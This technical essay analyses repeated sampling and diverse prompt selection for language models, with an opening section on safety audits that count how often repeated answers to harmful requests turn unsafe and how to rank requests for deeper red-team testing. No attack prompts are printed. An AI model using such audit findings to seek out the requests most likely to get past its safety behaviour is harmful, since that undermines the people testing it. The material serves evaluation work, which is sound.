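Audits usually look for rare unsafe answers by repeating each request unchanged. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) collected up to five answers per request from four small models. The share of requests with at least one unsafe answer rose with the number of answers, and most of the increase came by about the third. The evidence is limited because simple rules labelled the answers and unsafe ones were rare, with only four unsafe cases for the model Gemma at three answers per request. A test that stops at five answers also can't show how many rarer failures remain, such as the 790 that Broadwater and Broadwater found for Qwen 2.5 7B only in their longer test.

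*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared short and long tests of four models on about 90 requests at temperature zero. With three answers per request, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B had similar safety scores of 0.989 and 0.978, where 1 is perfect. With 100 answers per request, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%. Broadwater concludes that short tests can substantially understate the risk.

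That conclusion is right about the number of requests that can go wrong, since the share of requests with no failures was lower in the longer test for all four models. But extra answers should make an average failure rate more precise without raising it, and in the larger study by Broadwater and Broadwater, the average barely changed. The safety score gives half credit to answers that neither clearly refuse nor cause clear harm, but this explains little of the gap between the two tests. Scoring the longer test the same way gives 0.924 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.876 for Gemma 3N E4B, well below their scores in the short test. Either something else differed between the tests, or the short one was unrepresentative.

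The definition of a failure can matter as much as the number of answers, and miss rates depend on it too. If only clearly harmful answers count, the failure rates in Broadwater's longer test fall to 1.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and 5.4% for Gemma 3N E4B. If answers without a clear refusal count too, Gemma's rate is about 11 times GPT-OSS's, but the ratio drops to 2.5 if incoherent answers also count.

Raising the temperature did not reliably make failures more common. As the temperature rose from 0 to 0.8, the average failure rate stayed roughly the same for three of the models and fell from about 8% to 3% for GPT-OSS-20B. Broadwater estimates that generating and judging 50 answers to each of 225 requests would cost about $0.95 per model, compared with $0.06 for three answers each. Judging an answer used about as many tokens as producing it. Because repetition is so cheap, a diverse set of prompts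 for an audit would have to find more failures than a large number of plain repetitions.

One comparison suggests that changing the instruction can matter more than repeating the request. Broadwater and Broadwater gave Qwen 2.5 7B 313 requests from StrongREJECT, another safety benchmark, with and without a short instruction to be careful and refuse harmful requests. In 25 attempts per request, 6 requests produced at least one unsafe answer with the instruction and 57 did without it. Of those 57, 36 did so within the first five attempts. But removing the instruction also changes the system being tested. If a company always deploys the model with the safety instruction, failures that occur only without it provide little evidence about the risk to users. An auditor who varies instructions has to use ones that the model could receive in actual use.

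### Ranking requests for deeper testing

Long tests of every request can still take a lot of computing. After the first round of five answers, 4,923 AIRBench requests had produced no unsafe answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Testing each with 150 more would require about 738,000 answers. Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which of these requests would fail in the longer test by training a classifier on the five-answer results, using features of each request's text and its embedding. For a fair test, they scored each request with a classifier not trained on any other request with the same intent.

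The 493 requests with the highest predicted risk, a tenth of the total, contained 201 of the 790 hidden failures (25.4%). A random tenth would contain 10% on average. Testing only those 493 requests would take about 370 answers per hidden failure found, instead of about 930. For Gemma 3n E4B, the top tenth contained 40 of 214 hidden failures (18.7%).

A simpler ranking did almost as well. It scored each request by its average similarity to the five most similar requests that had already failed. The top tenth contained 2.4 times as many hidden failures as a random tenth for Qwen and 1.7 times as many for Gemma. This is some evidence that texts with similar vectors tend to fail together, which is the assumption behind an embedding-based kernel. However, the texts here are the risky requests themselves, and the result may not hold for instructions placed with those requests.

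The ranking concentrates testing on requests that resemble known failures, while a DPP would spread testing across different kinds of request. Concentrating the tests finds more failures for the same number of answers, but it can miss unfamiliar kinds of failure. For Qwen, 589 hidden failures were outside the top tenth, so a low predicted risk is not evidence that a request is safe. An auditor could combine the two approaches by using predicted risk as the quality score in a DPP, which would favour risky requests but avoid testing many near-copies. The audits described here do not select for diversity, so they don't show whether this would find more failures than the ranking alone.

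## When diverse prompts do not help

Choosing prompts for diversity can fail for several reasons. The unusual prompt may perform too poorly to help, or the sampling temperature may already vary the answers enough. The kernel may compare the prompts' wording instead of their methods. Even with a good kernel, a simpler rule may pick an equally good set. Each cause has its own remedy, and a small experiment can test for each.

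### An unusual prompt that is too weak

Suppose a set already contains prompt A, and the second prompt will be either B, which is nearly a copy of A, or C, which fails on different questions. Choosing C gives the higher pass@2 only if

E[f_A f_C] < E[f_A f_B].

With the success rates used so far, the left side is 0.110 and the right side is 0.251, so C is clearly better. The table shows how weak C can become before it is no longer the better choice. C's success rate on counting puzzles stays at 0.2, while its rate on age puzzles falls from 0.8. The last column compares the two pairs' probabilities in the 2-DPP, using average success as quality and the same similarities as before.

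| C's success on age puzzles | C's average | Pass@2 of A with C | Probability of A with C, relative to A with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.890 | 7.1 times |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.820 | 4.5 times |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.750 | 2.5 times |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.715 | 1.8 times |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.680 | 1.1 times |

A with B has a pass@2 of 0.749, so the gain from pairing A with C instead disappears if C's solve rate on age puzzles falls to just under 40%. C's average is then 0.30, about half of B's. C's results on counting puzzles hardly matter, because A solves nearly all of them. Even if C failed every counting puzzle, it would need to solve only 43% of age puzzles to match B as A's partner.

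In the last two rows, the 2-DPP still favours C although B is now the better choice. Giving quality more weight would correct this, but a prompt's average success rate doesn't show which kinds of puzzle it solves. A prompt that solves 30% of each kind has the same average as C in the third row, yet its pass@2 with A is only 0.72.

A direct test is to run A on the development questions, then run B and C on the ones A gets wrong. This works because dividing both sides of the condition by E[f_A] gives each candidate's failure rate on those questions. With the original success rates, C would solve 72.5% of them and B about 37%. Twenty development questions would yield only about eight that A gets wrong, and the standard error of the difference would be about 25 percentage points. With 100 development questions, it would be about 11 points. For a larger set of prompts, the test uses the questions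 that every other prompt in the set gets wrong, and there will be fewer of them.

### Variety from temperature

Raising the temperature may already vary the answers so much that different prompts add little. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tested this in AIMO 3, a competition that gives a program five hours to answer 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The main model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, made up to eight attempts at each problem and could run Python code during each one. A vote that gave more weight to more confident attempts decided the final answer.

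The original prompt asked for step-by-step work with planning and verification. The three alternatives told the model to start with small cases, to work backwards, or to identify the problem type and recall the standard techniques. The table shows the number of problems solved. Each figure appears to come from a single run, except the figure for the original prompt at temperature 1.0, which comes from 21 runs.

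| Prompts for the eight attempts | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original eight times | 39.3 (average) | 38 |
| Original five times, each alternative once | 40 | |
| Original three times, alternatives two, two and one | 40 | |
| Each of the four twice | 38 | 36 |
| Small cases eight times | 37 | |
| Work backwards eight times | 39 | |
| Identify the type eight times | 36 | |

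Two of the three mixes at a temperature of 1.0 scored slightly above the original prompt's average, so the figures don't support Nitarach's conclusion that performance falls monotonically as diversity increases. The runs are also noisy. The 21 runs with the original prompt scored between 34 and 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7. A prompt that told the model to start by writing code scored 41, then 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated it.

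The three mixes at a temperature of 1.0 averaged 39.3, the same as the original prompt. If their results are as noisy as the original's, their true effect could be anything from a loss of about two problems to a gain of about two. Detecting a one-problem difference at two standard errors would take about 23 runs of each configuration.

If high temperature makes diverse prompts redundant, they should help more when the temperature is low. The comparison at a temperature of 0.5 tests this more directly. The equal mix scored 36, two problems below the original prompt alone. But two runs of the same configuration typically differ by about 2.4 problems, so one run of each is weak evidence.

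These results show that mixing this set of prompts gave no large gain in a vote of eight. They also support Nitarach's point that the choice of model matters more, since the smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 35, 28 and 30 problems in three runs with eight attempts each, far below the larger model. Weak prompts could explain the missing gain as well as temperature could, because each alternative also scored below the original prompt when used alone.

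One can separate the two explanations by running the best single prompt and the mixed set at several temperatures and comparing each at its best temperature. In the HumanEval test by Wang and colleagues, random instructions kept a lead of about four problems under this comparison. If a checker is available, the comparison should use pass@k, which Nitarach did not measure for the mixed sets.

### A correlation estimate that is always negative

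Nitarach gives a second argument for why diverse prompts could not have helped, which is that the errors of repeated attempts were already uncorrelated. If the errors of N attempts have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent attempts. With ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6. Diverse prompts are meant to lower ρ, so they would have nothing to do if ρ were already zero or negative.

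For a problem with v correct answers out of N, Nitarach sets p̂ = v/N and estimates the correlation as

ρ̂ = [v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − p̂²] / [p̂(1 − p̂)].

All 19 estimates, from four models, are negative. However, the formula can't give any other result. The first term in the numerator is p̂(v − 1)/(N − 1), so the numerator equals

p̂ [(v − 1)/(N − 1) − v/N] = p̂ (v − N) / (N(N − 1)) = −p̂(1 − p̂) / (N − 1).

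Dividing by p̂(1 − p̂) leaves

ρ̂ = −1/(N − 1).

The number of correct answers cancels out, so the estimate depends only on the number of attempts. The values Nitarach reports for larger N are −0.167, −0.143, −0.100 and −0.067, which are −1/(N − 1) for N = 7, 8, 11 and 16. Nitarach notes that −0.5 is the mathematical minimum for three attempts and interprets only the sign in those cases, but the formula also forces the sign to be negative. The proposed explanation, that wrong answers scatter over many values, can't be right because the formula doesn't use the wrong answers.

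The mistake is to compute p̂ separately for each problem. Drawing a correct answer from a fixed batch leaves a slightly smaller share of correct answers for the second draw, which produces the small negative value. The correlation that makes repeated attempts less useful comes from differences in difficulty between problems, so estimating it requires the average success rate over all problems.

Suppose the model gets seven of eight attempts right on one problem and one of eight on another. The printed formula gives a correlation of −0.143 for both. Across both problems, the success rate is 0.5. Two different attempts are both correct 75% of the time on the first problem and never on the second, or 37.5% on average. The correlation is then (0.375 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.5, and eight attempts are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. The analysis also leaves out the problems that show the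 strongest correlation, those with all attempts right or all wrong, because the formula divides by zero there.

Other figures in the paper suggest that the true correlation between attempts was well above zero. The average attempt by gpt-oss-120b was right 69% of the time. If attempts were independent across the whole set, 20 attempts at a problem would almost never all fail. But the competition's hosts estimated that 20 attempts per problem solve about 45.5 of the 50 problems in the private set, which leaves four or five unsolved. The two figures come from different set-ups, but that could hardly explain so large a discrepancy. There was therefore some correlation for different prompts to reduce, although these prompts may not have reduced it.

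The hosts' figure also shows how many correct answers a vote can lose. Nitarach says the best run, which scored 42, was six points below the 45.5 problems solved at least once in 20 attempts. The difference is actually 3.5, and it is the original prompt's average of 39.3 that is roughly six points below. Nitarach attributes the gap to correct answers that were outvoted, but some of it must come from the number of attempts, since the vote had only eight.

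### Different wording and different methods

A DPP can also pick prompts that look different but lead the model to the same solution. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) separates surface diversity, such as different wording, notation and layout, from approach diversity. It counts two correct solutions as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently, or view it differently, for example through coordinates instead of classical geometry.

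Seventeen people with engineering-related degrees judged 80 pairs of solutions to problems from MATH, with two judgements per pair. They agreed on 80% of the pairs. Lee and colleagues compared these labels with two automatic measures, one based on shared word pairs and the other on the cosine distance between embeddings. Both measures sometimes put two versions of the same approach further apart than two different approaches.

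One reason is that correct solutions share a lot of text even when their approaches differ, because they restate the problem and format the answer in the same way. Typically, about 61% of the words overlapped, and both measures did worse on problems with more overlap. The other reason is that solutions can word the same approach differently. Rewriting *y* = *mx* + *b* as *mx* − *y* + *b* = 0 doesn't change the method, but small rewrites like this pushed solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches.

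In a larger test, GPT-5.2 grouped solutions by approach, matching the human labels on 85% of pairs. Embedding distance usually distinguished a set with one approach from a set with two, but it was much less reliable at distinguishing two from three, or three from four. This is a serious weakness for choosing prompts, because after the first two or three choices, the kernel is needed to identify which prompt adds another method to an already varied set.

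Lee and colleagues also retested the determinant-based training method of Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, which rewards a model for responses whose embeddings span a large volume. They measured the average number of different approaches in 16 correct solutions. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average was 2.30 before training. Across three training runs, it fell to 1.71 with an ordinary reward for correct answers and to 1.69 with the determinant added. Adding the determinant therefore did not measurably help preserve the variety of approaches, at least with these embeddings.

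Different approaches may still be useful. To test this, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write several solution plans for each problem, and a second model solved the problem repeatedly under each plan. They then built equal-sized sets of answers from one, two or four randomly chosen plans. Individual answers were equally likely to be correct in every kind of set, so only the number of approaches differed. Each table cell shows the percentage of problems solved with one approach, then with four.

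| Model | Pass@4 | Pass@16 | Majority vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.2 / 71.9 | 81.7 / 86.2 | 58.1 / 64.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.3 / 61.5 | 69.3 / 77.0 | 45.0 / 57.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.5 / 79.7 | 83.9 / 89.2 | 65.2 / 71.6 |

For Llama and GPT-4o-mini, four answers from four approaches solved about as many problems as eight answers from one approach. The argument for random mixing already guarantees that pass@k won't fall on average, so the main findings are the size of the gain and the improvement in voting, which has no such guarantee.

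Lee and colleagues' test favours diversity because they kept only problems with at least three workable approaches and compared the mixed sets with a randomly chosen plan, not the best one. In AIMO 3, the baseline was a prompt that did better than each alternative, which may be why mixing helped much less there. The gain also depended on the source of the plans. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own, going from one approach to four raised pass@16 by only 2.1 points, from 84.6% to 86.7%.

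The model must also be able to carry out the different approaches. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B to write three different approaches in a single response and another copy to write one approach in three formats. The first copy was 11.7 points more accurate on problems where the model could succeed with several approaches. On 30 problems where only a stronger model could do so, the difference was 3.5 points and could have been due to chance.

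These experiments compare finished solutions, but the same check can be done on the instructions that a prompt selector compares. One can write a few paraphrases of each prompt and see whether their vectors lie closer together than those of prompts that call for different methods. If they don't, some of the selected prompts will be rewordings of others. One can also run pairs of prompts that the kernel scores as dissimilar and see whether the model solves the questions in different ways.

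### What PoolDPP's embeddings missed

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* tests the embeddings in PoolDPP, which selects responses, by editing solutions from GSM8K in two ways. A critical edit changes the final answer, either alone or along with an arithmetic operation. A surface edit changes list markers, spacing and words such as "so" and "therefore". A useful embedding would move further after a critical edit than after a surface edit.

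With Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, changing the answer moved the embedding further than a surface edit did in only 5% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. Changing an operation moved it further in 35%. Instructing the embedding model to ignore wording and represent the arithmetic raised these figures to 15% and 84%.

Picking a diverse set of solutions from a larger pool did not improve on ordinary sampling. For each of 50 questions, Gemma-2-9B wrote pools of 100 solutions, and PoolDPP picked ten. Its best pass@10 was 0.915, whether it drew sets at random or built them greedily, compared with 0.925 for ten ordinary samples at the same temperature. Greedy selection also lowered the share of correct solutions from 68% to 50%, so much of the added variety consisted of wrong answers.

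When the researchers added each solution's final answer to its vector and gave that answer nearly all the weight, pass@10 rose to 0.975, close to the 0.987 possible by checking the whole pool. The determinant can therefore work well when its vectors capture what matters. But this kernel mostly ensures that the ten selected solutions have different final answers. Grouping the solutions by answer and checking one from each group could do much the same without a DPP.

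With only 50 questions, the gain from 0.925 to 0.975 is two or three questions. PoolDPP also had to generate 100 solutions to choose ten, while ordinary sampling generated only ten. A prompt selector can't use this method, because it has to choose before any answers exist. The closest equivalent is a kernel trained on past successes and failures.

PoolDPP did better on 100 harder problems from MATH, using the embeddings with the added instruction and no encoded answers. Greedy selection raised pass@10 from 0.735 to 0.777. Gains were five to nine points on the three hardest of the five difficulty levels and about one point or less on the other two. Drawing sets at random from the same kind of kernel gained at most 1.3 points and at some settings did worse than ordinary sampling. Embeddings that track wording therefore make PoolDPP less effective, but it can still help where many questions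 remain unsolved.

### Simpler ways to spread a selection

Even when diversity helps, a determinant may not be necessary. On the MATH problems, the researchers also tried K-means, which sorts the vectors into ten clusters and takes the most likely response from each. Its best pass@10 was 0.763, which the test could not reliably distinguish from PoolDPP's 0.777.

Stochastic beam search did best of the general methods on GSM8K, with a pass@10 of 0.938. It draws ten responses without replacement as the model writes them, and uses neither embeddings nor a large pool. Each method's reported score comes from its best setting on the test questions, so small differences between scores mean little.

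Choosing prompts at random can also work almost as well. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* describes a method that predicts whether a model's answer is correct, partly from the model's results on the 20 most similar reference questions. Choosing the reference questions with a k-DPP worked only slightly better than choosing them at random, though the researchers don't report by how much. They kept the k-DPP because the method already needed the embeddings, so it added almost no computation.

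That study selects data rather than instructions, and a large random sample of questions will include most common types. Five prompts from a pool of 200 are a much smaller sample, so a random choice is more likely to be poor. Still, a random set of decent prompts requires no embeddings or tuning, and any selection method should have to outperform it.

Facility location is another alternative. Its name comes from the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. It gives a set S the score

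F(S) = the sum, over every item i in the pool, of the largest s_ij for any j in S.

A set scores well if every item in the pool is similar to at least one item in the set. The score has diminishing returns and, as long as similarities aren't negative, never falls when the set grows. Greedy selection is therefore guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score for a set of the same size, a guarantee it lacks for an ordinary determinant.

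Facility location selects typical items, while maximizing a determinant selects items that are far from one another. Suppose a pool has two groups of five prompts and one odd prompt. Similarities are 0.8 within a group, 0.3 between groups, and 0 between the odd prompt and every other prompt. If all qualities are equal and k = 2, the determinant is 0.91 for one prompt from each group and 1 for any pair with the odd prompt, so maximizing it selects the odd prompt. The facility location score is 8.4 for one prompt from each group and 6.7 for a pair with the odd prompt.

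The better choice depends on whether the odd prompt solves questions that all the others miss or is irrelevant advice left in the pool. Facility location is safer when quality scores are too noisy to identify useless prompts, but it can leave out a rare and valuable one. If the customers are development questions instead of prompts, and s_ij is 1 when prompt j solves question i and 0 otherwise, F(S) is the number of questions that the set solves. Greedy coverage is therefore a form of facility location that uses success records instead of embeddings.

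One can test whether the determinant helps by giving every selection method the same prompt pool, development questions and number of answers. The comparison should include random choice, top-scoring selection, greedy coverage and facility location.

### Easy questions, poor pools and large budgets

No selection method can gain more than the share of questions that repeating the best prompt leaves unsolved. On GSM8K, ten ordinary samples already achieved 94% of what PoolDPP could have reached with a perfect choice from its pool, compared with 83% on the MATH problems. Before building a kernel, one can estimate the largest possible gain by running the best prompt k times on some development questions.

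The pool may also lack a prompt that improves on A, even when improvement is possible. To check, one can run A again on the questions it has just failed and compare the result with those of the other prompts. If none of them beats A's second run, repeating A is the better use of the budget. With 199 other prompts, one will probably seem better by luck, so the best one needs a second test on new questions. If it fails that test, the remedy is to write new prompts aimed at the unsolved questions.

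Allowing more attempts can shrink the advantage of diverse prompts, because repeating one prompt eventually solves any question it has a reasonable chance of solving. The table compares using prompt A for every attempt with splitting the attempts equally between prompts A and C.

| Attempts | A only | A and C equally | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 89.0% | 14.0 |
| 4 | 88.0% | 98.7% | 10.7 |
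| 10 | 98.6% | more than 99.9% | 1.4 |
| 20 | 99.96% | more than 99.99% | 0.04 |

The advantage lasts longer when some questions are very hard for A, and it never disappears if A can't answer them correctly at all. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the gain from using four approaches fell only slightly when the number of answers rose from four to 16, from 9.2 points to 7.7 for Llama and from 6.2 to 5.3 for GPT-4o-mini. A DPP also can't repeat a prompt, so it must add weaker ones once it has used the good ones.

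Finally, a gain in pass@k is of little use if no checker can identify the correct answers. When a reward model that scored the steps of each solution chose among Llama's 16 answers from four approaches, accuracy was 54.9%, below both the 57.4% from majority voting and the pass@16 of 77.0%. Without a reliable checker, prompts should be compared by the accuracy of the final answer the user receives, even if that favours a less diverse set.
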